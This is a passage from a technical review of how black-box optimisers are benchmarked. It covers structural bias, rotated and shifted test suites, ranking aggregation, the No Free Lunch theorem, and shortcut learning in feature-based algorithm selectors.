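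### Detecting bias on a purely random objective

A shift test detects a preference only through its effect on scores. Researchers can look for preferences more directly by removing the landscape. In *Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation*, Kudela, Bäck and van Stein (2026) define structural bias as a systematic preference for certain regions of the search space that is independent of the objective values. Centre bias and a preference for the edges of the box are both forms of it. Kudela et al. argue that an optimiser should ideally find an optimum with comparable effort wherever it lies.

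The standard test comes from *Structural bias in population-based algorithms* (Kononova, Corne and colleagues, 2018). It uses an objective called f₀, which returns a new random number between 0 and 1 at every evaluation. The numbers don't depend on position, so they can't guide a search. If an optimiser spreads its points evenly, the best points from many runs will also be spread evenly, because each point is equally likely to receive the lowest number. Any clustering must therefore come from the optimiser.

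For example, if an unbiased optimiser is run 100 times, the first coordinate of its best point should fall in the middle half of its range in about 50 runs, with a standard deviation of 5. If it does so in 80 runs, the optimiser almost certainly favours the middle.

Kononova, Corne and colleagues ran a standard genetic algorithm 50 times on f₀ in 30 variables, with 300,000 evaluations per run. The best points were spread almost evenly with a population of 5, but clustered clearly around the centre with a population of 100. In a particle swarm, which moves its candidates towards the best points found so far, the best points gathered near the corners of the box when the swarm had 5 members and towards one corner when it had 100.

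The result for the genetic algorithm is surprising because people often enlarge a population to search more widely. The result probably arises partly because the algorithm blends pairs of candidates. Most new candidates lie between their parents, so the population contracts towards its own average. On a range from 0 to 1, the average of 5 random starting points typically lies about 0.13 from the middle, compared with about 0.03 for 100 points. Kononova, Corne and colleagues prove that, for a simplified version of the algorithm, the population's variance shrinks on average whenever it is above a certain level, and that this level approaches zero as the population grows.

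The bias was expected to matter most on difficult functions, which keep a population scattered for longer. Tests on a competition suite partly support this. Larger populations failed to find good solutions near the boundary on a version of Ackley's function whose optimum lies there, while functions with a single valley tended to be less sensitive.

The newer BIAS toolbox automates the detection by applying 39 statistical tests to the best points, and its successor Deep-BIAS uses a neural network. *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance* (van Stein, Thomson and Kononova, 2024) used Deep-BIAS to classify 435,456 configurations of the evolution strategy CMA-ES. Deep-BIAS classed 82% as biased towards the centre, 5% as biased towards the edges and 9% as unbiased.

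van Stein and colleagues suggest that the centre bias arises because CMA-ES samples from a rounded cloud of points, which fits poorly into the corners of a box. A circle that just fits into a square covers 79% of it. In 30 dimensions, a ball that just fits into a box covers only about two parts in 100 trillion. The bias towards the edges has a simpler source. All the configurations that the network confidently placed in this class used a rule that moves any candidate outside the box to the nearest point on its boundary.

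CMA-ES is nevertheless among the most reliable general-purpose optimisers. A bias on f₀ is therefore weaker evidence against a method than a high score in Kůdela's test. The values of an ordinary objective contain information, and an optimiser that uses it well can overcome a weak preference for the centre.

### Sensitivity to the coordinate axes

Optimisers can also favour certain directions. LaTorre, Molina and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in Bio-inspired Optimization Research*, warn about methods that search mainly along the coordinate axes. Such methods do well on separable functions, so test designers rotate functions to remove this advantage, just as they shift them to counter centre bias.

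*SN-EDA* (2026) compares two optimisers that fit a normal distribution to the better candidates and draw new ones from it. UMDA models each variable separately, while EMNA also models how the variables vary together. On a rotated ellipsoid in 30 variables, UMDA's average error was about 562,000 and EMNA's was about 4,400. On Rastrigin, rotation increased UMDA's error from 0.10 to 0.80, which was still far below EMNA's error of about 36 with or without rotation. The optimum was near the centre of the box in all these runs, so they don't show how either method performs when it is elsewhere.

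Rotation has its own drawback, because the axes of a practical problem usually represent real quantities. Meunier, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Optimization Revisited*, point out that rotating a real problem could mix temperature, distance and electric intensity into a single variable. Rotation can also hide dummy variables, which have no effect on the objective. An optimiser can learn to ignore these in the original problem, but after a random rotation nearly every variable affects the result. Meunier and colleagues therefore include both rotated and unrotated functions in their benchmark collection.

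Ambrosini's building-performance problem supports them. It has 22 variables, four of them yes-or-no choices, and the building's energy demand depends mainly on insulation, air-change rate and the height of the window sill. Ambrosini's own solver MERLIN had the best median on all seven shifted and rotated functions in 30 variables, but it came eighth or ninth of 11 on the building's three objectives. Variants of differential evolution, which can change a few variables and leave the rest alone, did best. Ambrosini attributes this to the yes-or-no choices and the small number of important variables. One problem is not enough to tell which of the two mattered more, but anyone who had chosen a solver by testing only on rotated functions would have picked the wrong one for this building.

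A function labelled as rotated may not be rotated in practice. Sroka and Wierzchoń note that the reference code for one "shifted and rotated" function in the CEC 2017 suite computes the value from the coordinates before rotation, so switching the rotation on or off has no effect on that function.

### Why shifting is only a partial cure

BBOB's random shifts stop an optimiser from doing well by always heading for the same point, but the shifted optima still follow a pattern. Long and colleagues plotted the optimum's position in 500 instances of each BBOB function. For most functions, each coordinate of the optimum is equally likely to be anywhere from −4 to 4, while the search box runs from −5 to 5. Seven functions are exceptions. For example, the optimum of the Rosenbrock function f8 stays within a smaller region, and the optimum of the linear slope is on the boundary.

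For most of the suite, then, the optimum never lies in the outer tenth at either end of a variable's range. The permitted region makes up 64% of the box in two variables but only about 1% in 20, because nearly every point in a 20-variable box has at least one coordinate in the excluded margins. Practical optima can lie right at a limit, for instance when the cheapest design uses the thinnest wall that the rules permit. Long and colleagues conclude that the suite may under-represent problems with optima near the boundary.

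The centre of the box is still a good place to start on BBOB's shifted spheres, where its average error is 5.3 per variable, compared with 13.7 for a random point. Long and colleagues found a similar advantage for central points across the whole suite.

Starting at the centre is sensible when nothing else is known, because it minimises the expected squared distance to a randomly placed optimum. Meunier and colleagues cite evidence that concentrating on the centre helps when a user has to choose all candidates before seeing any results, especially with many variables. They add that zero can be special in real problems, for example when a penalty on complexity favours small values. Centre bias is harmful when it keeps pulling the search towards the centre after the objective values have begun to favour other regions.

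Van Stein and colleagues studied how different biases interact with the optimum's position. They selected 56 CMA-ES variants with clear bias classes, including 10 unbiased ones, and tested them on two-variable blends of the sphere with four other BBOB functions. For each blend, they placed the optimum at the centre, near the edge in both coordinates, near the edge in one coordinate, or at random in the inner part of the box.

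Variants of every class did best when the optimum was at the centre, even those with a bias towards the edges. When it was near an edge, the centre-biased variants generally did best, followed by the unbiased ones, while the edge-biased variants often got stuck. van Stein and colleagues suspect this happened because of the rule that moves candidates that leave the search space onto its boundary. They did not test these differences statistically, and the pattern may change with more variables. But the results give reason to doubt that an optimiser does best when the optimum lies in the region its structural bias favours.

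Moving an optimum can also change the landscape around it. Gallagher's function with 101 peaks, one of the four functions, originally has its optimum near the edge, at the bottom of half a funnel. Placing the optimum at the centre appears to have completed the funnel, and the optimisers then found the optimum very easily. Anyone comparing results for different positions therefore has to check whether the optimum's surroundings have changed.

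## When rankings on artificial suites do not carry over to practical problems

Shifts and rotations remove some shortcuts from a test suite, but even a suite without shortcuts can reward abilities that practical problems do not require. Only experiments can show how often a ranking fails to carry over for this reason. There is also a theorem about what can be concluded from a ranking alone, and people often overstate or understate its implications.

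### What the No Free Lunch theorem implies

Wolpert and Macready proved that all optimisers have the same average score, for any given evaluation budget, under four conditions. The search space and the set of possible objective values are finite, as they are on any computer. The optimisers never evaluate the same point twice. Their scores depend only on the objective values they find. Every assignment of objective values to points is equally likely.

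A search space of three points, each with a value of 0 or 1, is enough to check this. There are eight possible functions, from 000 to 111. An optimiser that may evaluate two points to find a 0 fails only if both values are 1. This happens on two of the eight functions, whichever two points it evaluates. Choosing the second point based on the first value does not help, because that value carries no information about the other points.

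If the value changes at most once along the row, which rules out 010 and 101, checking the two ends finds a 0 on five of the six remaining functions, while checking the first two points finds one on only four. If instead the two ends always have equal values (000, 010, 101 or 111), checking the first two points does better, succeeding on three of the four functions, while checking the ends succeeds on two.

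For a smaller set of equally likely functions, the theorem's equality holds only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's values among the points gives another function in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition because similar designs tend to have similar values, and shuffling would destroy that pattern. Sala and Müller (2020), in *Benchmarking for Metaheuristic Black-Box Optimization*, note that the sets of problems to which the theorem does not apply have properties one might expect of real problems.

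The theorem therefore does not show that all optimisers are equally good in practice. An optimiser that does well on useful problems has to do worse on others, but those others may be shapeless functions that nobody wants to optimise. Even when the theorem does not apply, that alone does not identify the better optimiser. In the three-point example, a user has to know which set of functions applies before choosing where to look. García-Martínez, Rodriguez and Lozano (2012) observe in *Arbitrary function optimisation with metaheuristics* that published results reflect the benchmark as well as the algorithms, so a recommendation for a new problem may always be open to dispute.

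### Averages depend on the mix of functions

To pick a winner, competition organisers combine results on many functions into one number. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the CEC Single-Objective Competitions (2010–2024)* (Novák, Bezděk and colleagues, 2026) gives the average ranks of five entrants in the 2018 competition, separately for each class of function in 50 variables. The table shows two of the five. HS-ES, the winner, combines the sampling method of CMA-ES with one that needs less computation because it treats each variable separately. LSHADE-RSP is a form of differential evolution. Hybrid functions use different formulas for different groups of variables, and composition functions blend several landscapes into one.

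| Class | Functions | HS-ES | LSHADE-RSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valley | 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Many valleys | 7 | 1.57 | 3.14 |
| Hybrid | 10 | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| Composition | 10 | 2.90 | 2.50 |
| Average with equal weight per function | 29 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| Average with equal weight per class | | 2.57 | 2.19 |

HS-ES ranks ahead if every function counts equally, and LSHADE-RSP ranks ahead if every class counts equally. (The published overall ranks, 2.29 and 2.36, differ slightly from the function averages.) Adding two more one-valley functions with the same results would also have put LSHADE-RSP ahead. Either weighting is defensible, because the organisers did not draw the functions from a population of problems that could determine the weights. Kononova and colleagues call averages over BBOB "rather meaningless" for the same reason. The ranks within each class are more informative, since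 a user who knows that a problem has a single valley can look up the relevant row.

Averaging ranks has a further defect, because each optimiser's rank depends on which others are compared. Suppose optimiser A beats B on two functions and B beats A on a third, so A has the better average rank. Two weaker optimisers are then added, which lose to both A and B on the first two functions but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that function, so its average rank becomes 2 and B leads with 1.67, although neither A's nor B's results have changed. Opara and Arabas, who examined the CEC and BBOB procedures, warn that judging algorithms by their ranks on each problem can be misleading, and use a consistency axiom from economics to explain why.

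Average ranks also favour consistency. L-SRTDE, which won in 2024, came first on only one of the ten composition functions and third on seven. Its rival EACOP came first on four and last of the six optimisers on five. Consistency is useful to someone who faces many different problems, but an engineer with one expensive problem wants the optimiser that is best on that problem.

### Different suites, different winners

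*Choice of benchmark optimization problems does matter* (Piotrowski, Napiorkowski and Piotrowska, 2023) reports the largest comparison across suites. It tested 73 algorithms, published between the 1960s and 2022, on the artificial CEC sets from 2014, 2017 and 2020 and the CEC 2011 set of real-world problems. Almost all the algorithms that did best on CEC 2020 were moderate to poor on the older sets, including the real-world one. The algorithms that did best on the older sets were more flexible.

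The split lies between CEC 2020 and the earlier sets, two of which are also artificial, so it does not reflect a failure of artificial problems in general. CEC 2020 has fewer problems than the earlier sets, so an algorithm can win by suiting a handful of functions. It also allows far more evaluations, which gives slow, thorough methods time to overtake fast ones. We cannot tell from the rankings alone how much each difference contributed. Finding out would require running the 2020 functions with the older evaluation budgets and the older functions with the larger ones.

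Bujok provides some evidence on the two effects in *Test and real-world optimisation problems*, which compares 17 optimisers on the artificial CEC 2014 set and the 22 real-world problems of CEC 2011. On the real-world problems, he recorded the best values at three stages of each run. The table gives mean ranks for seven of the optimisers, the first four of which are forms of differential evolution.

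| Optimiser | CEC 2014 | CEC 2011, 50,000 evaluations | 100,000 | 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jSO | 2.5 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| L-SHADE | 3.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CoBiDE | 3.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| SHADE4 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Firefly Algorithm | 6.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| Cuckoo Search | 7.6 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Random search | 15.4 | 14.6 | 14.5 | 14.1 |

Changing only the budget moved jSO from eighth place after 50,000 evaluations to first after 150,000 on the same real problems. This probably overstates the effect of budget, because jSO and L-SHADE shrink their populations on a schedule that ends with the full budget. At 50,000 evaluations they were a third of the way through that schedule, and they would have converged sooner in a run planned for 50,000. A user whose simulation time runs out early would still have been better off with SHADE4.

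At the full budget, the optimisers ranked similarly on artificial and real problems. The same four led both lists, and the Bat Algorithm came last on both. The correlation between the two rankings, calculated from Bujok's mean ranks, is 0.79. The main exception is the Firefly Algorithm, which fell from fifth place on the artificial problems to sixteenth on the real ones, below random search. Without it, the correlation is 0.94. Bujok concludes that good results on artificial problems do not guarantee good results in real applications, and the Firefly Algorithm's fall supports this. But any of the top four on the artificial set would have been a good choice for CEC 2011.

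Piotrowski and colleagues ran every algorithm with the settings its inventors had proposed, and they recommend repeating the comparison with each algorithm tuned separately for each problem set. Inventors who developed their methods for long runs may have chosen settings that suit only long runs, in which case tuning would narrow the gap. Novák and colleagues describe the finding as a "significant negative correlation" between performance on CEC 2020 and CEC 2011. This is a stronger claim than the one in Piotrowski and colleagues' abstract, because the best algorithms on one set could be mediocre on another even if the two rankings were unrelated.

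### How the CEC suites shaped their winners

Novák and colleagues trace the competition winners from 2010 to 2024 and argue that changes in the test functions decided which kinds of optimiser succeeded. They place the turning point in 2014, when the organisers applied dense rotations throughout the suite. Variants of L-SHADE, the winner that year, dominated the following competitions.

The argument rests on how optimisers combine candidates. Imagine a narrow valley along the diagonal of a plane, with two good candidates on its floor at (0, 0) and (3, 3). A genetic algorithm that swaps coordinates between them produces (0, 3) or (3, 0), both high on the valley walls. In differential evolution, with a scale factor F, the new candidate is instead

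v = x₁ + F × (x₂ − x₃)

With x₁ = (1, 1), F = 0.5 and the two candidates above, v is either (2.5, 2.5) or (−0.5, −0.5), and both lie on the valley floor. If the valley ran along an axis, swapping coordinates would also produce points on the floor. Rotation therefore handicaps coordinate swapping but not the step that produces v. Most versions of differential evolution also swap some coordinates after this step, so rotation still handicaps them. L-SHADE reduces the handicap by using its past successes to adjust how many coordinates it takes from the new candidate, and on rotated functions it ends up taking nearly all of them.

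This explains why methods that work coordinate by coordinate fell behind, but not why differential evolution overtook CMA-ES. CMA-ES also adapts to rotated valleys, and its hybrids took the top three places in the main 2013 competition. Novák and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES uses too much of a fixed budget learning the valley's orientation. That is plausible, but we cannot test it from a history of winners, because the functions and the entrants both changed from year to year.

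Novák and colleagues' main evidence that the artificial suites favour differential evolution is the 2011 competition, the only one in this history with exclusively real-world problems. A genetic algorithm, GA-MPC, won it, and they infer that genetic algorithms remain highly competitive on physics-based engineering tasks. In their own ranking table, however, methods based wholly or partly on differential evolution took every place from second to eighth, and the next genetic algorithm came ninth. Later variants of differential evolution also led Bujok's comparison on the same problems.

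Novák and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, arguing that one family could keep winning only by exploiting biases in the suites. The suites must have some structure that suits differential evolution, but any fixed list of functions has structure, and so do practical problems. The results on CEC 2011 suggest that practical problems share at least part of the structure that suits differential evolution.

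In 2021 the organisers ran the functions with and without transformations. APGSK-IMODE ranked first when the optimum was at the origin and fourth after shifts and rotations, while NL-SHADE-RSP rose from fifth to first. Novák and colleagues attribute these changes in rank to centre bias, but centre bias cannot be the whole explanation, because L-SHADE fell from third to eighth even though it passed Kůdela's shift test.

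Later winners are so complicated that it is hard to tell which parts produced their scores. The 2022 winner, EA4eigN100, contains four separate optimisers, and Biedrzycki counted 716 nontrivial lines in its source code. According to Novák and colleagues, he found that a version with two of the four optimisers switched off ranked higher than the official winner. He also found that many winning programs contain fixed numbers that the accompanying papers do not list, and that these often affected performance more than the advertised innovations. Someone who applies only the advertised idea to a practical problem may therefore leave out the part that won the competition.

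### Comparing the landscapes themselves

Rankings are an indirect way to find out whether artificial problems resemble real ones. Researchers can also compare the landscapes directly, for example with a local optima network, a map in which each node is a local optimum. They usually build it by basin-hopping, which descends to a local optimum, makes a random jump, descends again, and moves to the new optimum if it is no worse. Each move adds an edge to the map. All paths that end at the same lowest point form a funnel, and an optimiser in a funnel without the global optimum is likely to remain trapped.

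In *Synthetic vs. Real-world Continuous Landscapes*, Contreras-Cruz, Ochoa and Ramirez-Paredes mapped the landscapes of three classic test functions and two practical problems. One was a radar code design problem from CEC 2011, and the other was to place two, three or four cluster centres among 75 data points, with two variables per centre. They ran basin-hopping 100 times on each version.

| Problem | Variables | Share of runs that reached the global optimum | Global optima found |
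|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley 4 | 3, 5, 8 | 1.00 in each | 2 |
| Griewank | 3, 5, 8 | 1.00 in each | 1 |
| Schwefel 2.26 | 3, 5, 8 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.02 | 1 |
| Radar code | 3, 5, 8 | 1.00 in each | 7,014, 6,477, 1,934 |
| Clustering | 4, 6, 8 | 1.00 in each | 2, 6, 24 |

The practical problems had much smaller networks, no misleading funnels and many equally good solutions. The clustering problems had 2, 6 and 24 such solutions because two, three and four centres can be ordered in that many ways, and reordering them leaves the clusters unchanged. This symmetry comes from how the problem represents a solution, and a test function with a single optimum lacks it. Contreras-Cruz and colleagues conclude that improving algorithms on synthetic functions may be misleading.

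Their evidence for a difference in structure is stronger than for a difference in difficulty. Basin-hopping also solved two of the three test functions every time, so the finding that the practical problems were easier depends on Schwefel's function. The network sizes are not fully comparable either, because runs lasted 100 cycles on the practical problems and 200 to 4,000 on the test functions, and longer runs have more chances to find new optima. The sample is also small, with only two practical problems of at most eight variables each.

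A local optima network depends on the method used to build it. Adair, Ochoa and Malan (2019), in *Local Optima Networks for Continuous Fitness Landscapes*, found that the network's overall structure varies strongly with the length of the random jumps, and that extreme lengths break it into fragments. Tomassini (2022), in *A Local Optima Network View of Real Function Fitness Landscapes*, found a link between network measures and how hard a function is for optimisers. But Thomson, Renau and colleagues (2024), in *Stalling in Space*, point out that a network built by basin-hopping may give little insight into an optimiser that searches differently, such as CMA-ES. The network also leaves out how long a search gets stuck. On the ten-variable sphere, they found that CMA-ES made no progress for at least 80 evaluations at a place away from the function's only optimum, which means a local optima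 network cannot include that place.

Another approach is to compare sampled numerical features, like those that Long and colleagues computed for BBOB's instances. If these features captured the properties that affect optimiser performance, optimisers would rank in the same order on a slow problem and on a function that has the same features but is quick to evaluate. In his Leiden bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Exploratory Landscape Analysis for Replacing Real-World Optimization Problems*, van Berkel (2026) tested this on three car-crash design problems. A language model wrote and revised functions to bring 11 features close to those of each crash problem. Van Berkel then ran six optimisers on each crash problem and on nine of its imitations, of which three matched its features closely, three moderately and three poorly. He found no significant correlation between how closely the features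 matched and how similar the rankings were.

With nine imitations per problem and six optimisers, only a strong relationship would have been visible. Even the better imitations of two of the problems were not very close. Measuring the features also took 500 sample points per variable, while the optimisers were allowed 30 evaluations per variable, so the method would not yet help someone who can run only a few evaluations. Sampling can also miss a small region that decides the outcome. If the best valley fills a millionth of the search box, 2,500 random points have about one chance in 400 of landing in it, and two problems that differ only in that valley will almost always have the same measured features.

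### What users know about their own problems

Kononova and colleagues attribute this failure to the different goals of researchers and engineers. A researcher wants to know why an optimiser succeeds or fails and can run it thousands of times. An engineer wants a good solution to one resource-intensive problem and has little interest in the algorithm. Kononova and colleagues consider BBOB and the CEC suites useful for the researcher's goal, but call it misuse to choose optimisers for industry based on competitions on such suites or selectors trained on them.

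Kononova and colleagues cite a poll of practitioners that shows how hard it is to connect artificial suites to practical problems. For roughly 80% of the 45 submitted problems, many important properties were unknown, such as whether the objective was convex or even continuous. A large share of the problems also allowed fewer than 1,000 evaluations, too few to investigate such properties first. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and practitioners chose what to submit. Realistic test problems are also scarce. Kononova and colleagues consulted a repository of test problems, suites and generators in which only 15 of 63 entries came from real applications.

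Kononova and colleagues propose a shared collection of quick-to-evaluate problems modelled on real ones, each described by properties that a user can state without evaluating anything. A user would look up the most similar problem and run whichever optimiser did best on it. Some of the properties are easy to supply, such as the number of variables, the budget and the number of evaluations that can run in parallel. The poll suggests that many users do not know others, such as whether there are many valleys or whether the variables interact. Kononova and colleagues also leave open whether problems with similar descriptions have similar optimiser rankings. Van Berkel's result gives reason to doubt that they do, although he tested computed features and not users' descriptions.

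There is a good case for keeping unrealistic test functions. Sala and Müller, who also want benchmarks that generalise, quote the operations researcher John Hooker's argument that test problems should be "atypical but deliberately so", to isolate the effect of one characteristic at a time. Laboratory experiments in other sciences work this way. BBOB's ellipsoid serves this purpose with its extreme stretch factor, and Kononova and colleagues agree that the factor need not be realistic. Such a test can help explain an optimiser's performance, for example by showing that it slows down when variables interact. That explanation can carry over to a practical problem even when an average rank does not, provided the user knows that the problem's variables interact.

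When the user does not know what kind of landscape a problem has, the optimiser can sometimes find out. ICMAES-ILS, the winner of the main 2013 competition, began each run by trying both a form of CMA-ES and a simpler local search, then gave the rest of the budget to whichever had found better values. The local search was suited to simple landscapes and CMA-ES to landscapes with interacting variables. This approach uses the kind of knowledge that artificial functions provide without requiring the user to describe the problem. But the trial uses up evaluations, and a user with fewer than 1,000 has few to spare.

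## How models that choose an optimiser learn to recognise the test functions

ICMAES-ILS chose between two optimisers by trying both on the problem at hand. Algorithm selection replaces the trial with a prediction. A researcher runs a set of candidate optimisers, called a portfolio, on many training functions and records how well each one does. The researcher also computes a list of numbers that describe each function, called its landscape features, and then trains a machine learning model, often a random forest, to predict the optimisers' performance from these features.

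To use the trained selector on a new problem, someone evaluates a sample of points spread across the search space, computes the features from these points and their values, and runs the optimiser the model predicts will do best. A common sample size is 50 points per variable, so a ten-variable problem uses 500 evaluations before the chosen optimiser starts. Most early studies left these evaluations out of their results, as Tanabe (2021) points out in *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization*.

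Selectors are usually compared with the single best solver, the optimiser with the best average result on the training functions. Always running that optimiser requires neither a sample nor a model, so a selector is worthwhile only if it does better. *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems* (Kerschke and Trautmann, 2017) describes an early success, a selector that halved the single best solver's mean relative runtime on BBOB. Relative runtime is the expected number of evaluations on a function divided by the number that the best optimiser for that function needed.

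### Two landscape features

One widely used software package offers 343 features, according to Cenikj, Nikolikj and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Features Used for Representing Black-box Single-objective Continuous Optimization*. Two of the simpler kinds are easy to work out by hand. Take five sample points on two functions of one variable, the bowl (x − 0.4)² and the Aluffi-Pentini function along the line y = 0, which has two valleys:

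| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 5.76 | 1.96 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 2.56 |
| Two valleys | 1.80 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.15 | 2.20 |

Dispersion features compare the distances between the best points with the distances between all points. The five points are 2 apart on average. The bowl's best two points, 0 and 1, are 1 apart, so the ratio is 0.5. The other function's best two points, −1 and 1, are 2 apart, so the ratio is 1. A high ratio suggests that good solutions lie in separate regions.

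Meta-model features describe how well a simple formula fits the sampled values. The best-fitting parabola explains all the variation in the bowl's values and 91% in the other function's. A poor fit can indicate several valleys, but it can also have other causes.

### Two ways to split BBOB

A fair test of a selector uses functions that were absent from its training, and researchers have split BBOB into training and test sets in two main ways. In leave-instance-out testing, they train the selector on some instances of all 24 functions and test it on the rest. With five instances per function, each round uses 96 instances for training and 24 for testing. In leave-problem-out testing, they train the selector on all 115 instances of 23 functions and test it on the five instances of the remaining function, repeating this for each function.

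The instances of a test function are transformed copies of it, so under leave-instance-out validation every test instance has four near-copies in the training set, and optimisers usually perform similarly on all of them. A selector can therefore score well by recognising the function and choosing the optimiser that did best on its other instances, but this does not help with a function from outside the suite.

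Whether a selector beats the single best solver can depend on how the data are split between training and testing. In one of Tanabe's experiments on two-variable functions, the single best solver needed on average 5.8 times as many evaluations as the best optimiser for each function, counting a heavy penalty for failures. A selector that first tried a quick local search needed 3.5 times as many under leave-instance-out and 11.6 times under leave-problem-out.

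Kerschke and Trautmann used a split that falls between these two. They left out one function in one dimension but, as Tanabe explains, trained on the same function in three other dimensions. Some of their selector's advantage may therefore have come from recognising functions it had seen in training.

### How far recognition alone can go

Petelin and Cenikj (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, tested this possibility by giving models information that should be worthless for choosing an optimiser. They ran five optimisers, including CMA-ES and differential evolution, on 15 five-variable instances of each BBOB function, with 5,000 evaluations per run. They then trained random forests to predict the optimisers' ranking.

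Petelin and Cenikj measured the pairwise ranking error, the share of pairs of optimisers that a model puts in the wrong order. Five optimisers form ten pairs, so an error of 0.1 means one wrong pair per function on average. They gave one model 85 standard landscape features, a second model 85 features they had designed to be uninformative, and a third only the function's label, a number from 1 to 24. To compute each uninformative feature, they multiplied all sampled values by a constant, applied an arbitrary function such as a sine or a square root, and took a summary such as the mean. These features do not depend on where the sampled points lie.

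| Basis for the ranking | Error under leave-instance-out |
|---|---|
| Random order | about 0.5 |
| Mean ranks on the training set | about 0.3 |
| Deliberately uninformative features | about 0.13 |
| Standard landscape features | about 0.10 |
| Function label alone | 0.05 |

The model that used the label made half as many errors as the one that used standard features, even though the label does not describe the landscape. When whole problems were held out of training (leave-problem-out), every method except random order performed about equally well, and the standard features gave no clear advantage over predicting the mean ranks for every function.

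"Uninformative" is slightly too strong for the second feature set, because the distribution of a function's values depends on its landscape. Standard feature sets also include such statistics, for example the skewness of the values. Even without this feature set, the result for the label shows that a low error under leave-instance-out can come from recognition alone. This does not mean the standard features are worthless, and Petelin and Cenikj warn against using their comparison to judge whether a particular feature set is informative.

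A model can also score better under leave-instance-out just by getting better at recognising the test functions. The survey by Cenikj, Nikolikj and colleagues describes a feature set called TransOpt, one version of which comes from a neural network trained to identify which BBOB function a sample came from. The network is correct 70% to 80% of the time. Features like these could score very well under leave-instance-out whether or not they help on new functions.

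The leave-instance-out split is still reasonable when the new problem is another instance of a familiar one, as when a company solves the same planning problem every week with different data. Tanabe notes that this is often the case for selectors used on combinatorial problems, such as route planning. Petelin and Cenikj accept the split if researchers can justify it for their set of problems.

### Scores that depend on scale

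Petelin and Cenikj also warn that a model can predict optimisers' final errors well without correctly predicting which optimiser is better, because BBOB's functions differ enormously in scale.

Suppose optimisers A and B reach errors of 1 and 2 on one function, and errors of 2,000 and 1,000 on another whose values are about a thousand times larger. A model given only the scale of each function might predict 1.5 for both optimisers on the first and 1,500 for both on the second. Compared with predicting the overall mean of about 750 every time, this cuts the total squared error by more than 80%. But because the model predicts the same error for A and B on each function, its predictions give no basis for choosing between them.

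The same thing happened on BBOB, even under leave-problem-out. Petelin and Cenikj trained a random forest on a single feature, the difference between the highest and lowest sampled values. Its squared error was about a tenth that of a model that always predicted the mean, but the advantage disappeared when they converted the predicted errors into rankings. They recommend judging selectors by measures that do not depend on scale, such as the pairwise ranking error. They also admit that they used some of the practices they criticise in their earlier work.

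### The Rubber Ruler Test

Many researchers now rescale the sampled values to run from 0 to 1 before computing features, which removes differences in scale. The rescaled values still contain information that some optimisers never use. CMA-ES and other comparison-based optimisers use only the order of the values, so replacing f with e^f does not change their search. In the example above, the bowl's dispersion ratio also stays at 0.5, because the same two points remain the best. But the best-fitting parabola now explains only 87% of the variation, whether or not the values are rescaled afterwards. A selector that relies on this fit may change its prediction even though the right answer is the same.

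Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, use this mismatch as a test. They call it the Rubber Ruler Test, since a rubber ruler can stretch unevenly while its marks stay in order. Their main experiment used BBOB in ten variables and two comparison-based optimisers. These were a version of CMA-ES with restarts and a version of Nelder–Mead, which moves a small group of points by repeatedly replacing the worst one. They trained a neural network to predict from 59 features the probability that CMA-ES would win, using 100 instances of each function for training and ten others of each for testing.

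Tanaka and colleagues then applied a random increasing curve to the values of each test instance, computed the features again and reran both optimisers. The winning probabilities stayed exactly the same on all 240 instances, but the network's R² fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A second network, which received only the 36 features that such a curve cannot change, had an R² of 0.45 both before and after. The first network also had these 36 features, so it could have matched the second, but its predictions depended on features that carry information the optimisers do not use. Two other kinds of model gave similar results, with R² falling from 0.83 to 0.17 for each.

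The drop does not measure how much worse a selector would do in practice, because practical problems are not stretched copies of BBOB functions. Such stretching is plausible, though, since an engineer may choose to minimise either a cost or its logarithm. The drop is well established, but it is less certain that the full feature set ended up worse than the invariant one. That result held for these 24 functions, but when Tanaka and colleagues resampled the functions to imitate a different suite, the range of plausible differences included zero.

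### Rank-based features and stretched training data

One remedy is to replace each sampled value with its rank before computing the features, so that all 59 are immune to stretching. Another is data augmentation, which here means adding a stretched copy of every training instance and running the optimisers on it. Tanaka and colleagues tried both on three pairs of optimisers:

- CMA-ES and Nelder–Mead use only the order of the values.
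- SHADE and L-SHADE, two forms of differential evolution, compare candidates by order but use the size of each improvement to adapt their settings.
- BOBYQA fits a quadratic model to the values, and Dual Annealing uses differences in value to decide whether to accept a new point.

The table gives R² on original and stretched test instances. The stretched instances use kinds of curve absent from the augmented training data, so the first row differs slightly from the result above.

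| Pair | Features from | Original | Stretched | Original, after augmentation | Stretched, after augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, Nelder–Mead | Values | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| | Ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| SHADE, L-SHADE | Values | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| | Ranks | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| BOBYQA, Dual Annealing | Values | 0.78 | −0.81 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| | Ranks | 0.63 | −1.05 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

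Rank-based features almost eliminated the drop for the first two pairs, but lowered R² on the original instances by 0.15 to 0.19. Giving the network both kinds of feature avoided this loss but brought the drop back, because the network still relied on the values. With value-based features, augmentation raised R² on stretched instances for every pair and lowered it by 0.07 to 0.10 on the original ones. Augmentation reduced R² on the original instances most, by about 0.3, for the third pair with rank-based features.

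Stretching changes the performance of optimisers that use the values themselves, so a drop does not necessarily mean that the model relied on a shortcut. Ranks also remove information that these optimisers use, so the better remedy depends on the portfolio. For the first two pairs, combining rank-based features with twice as many ordinary training instances gave the best results on stretched instances, raising R² to 0.74 and 0.71.

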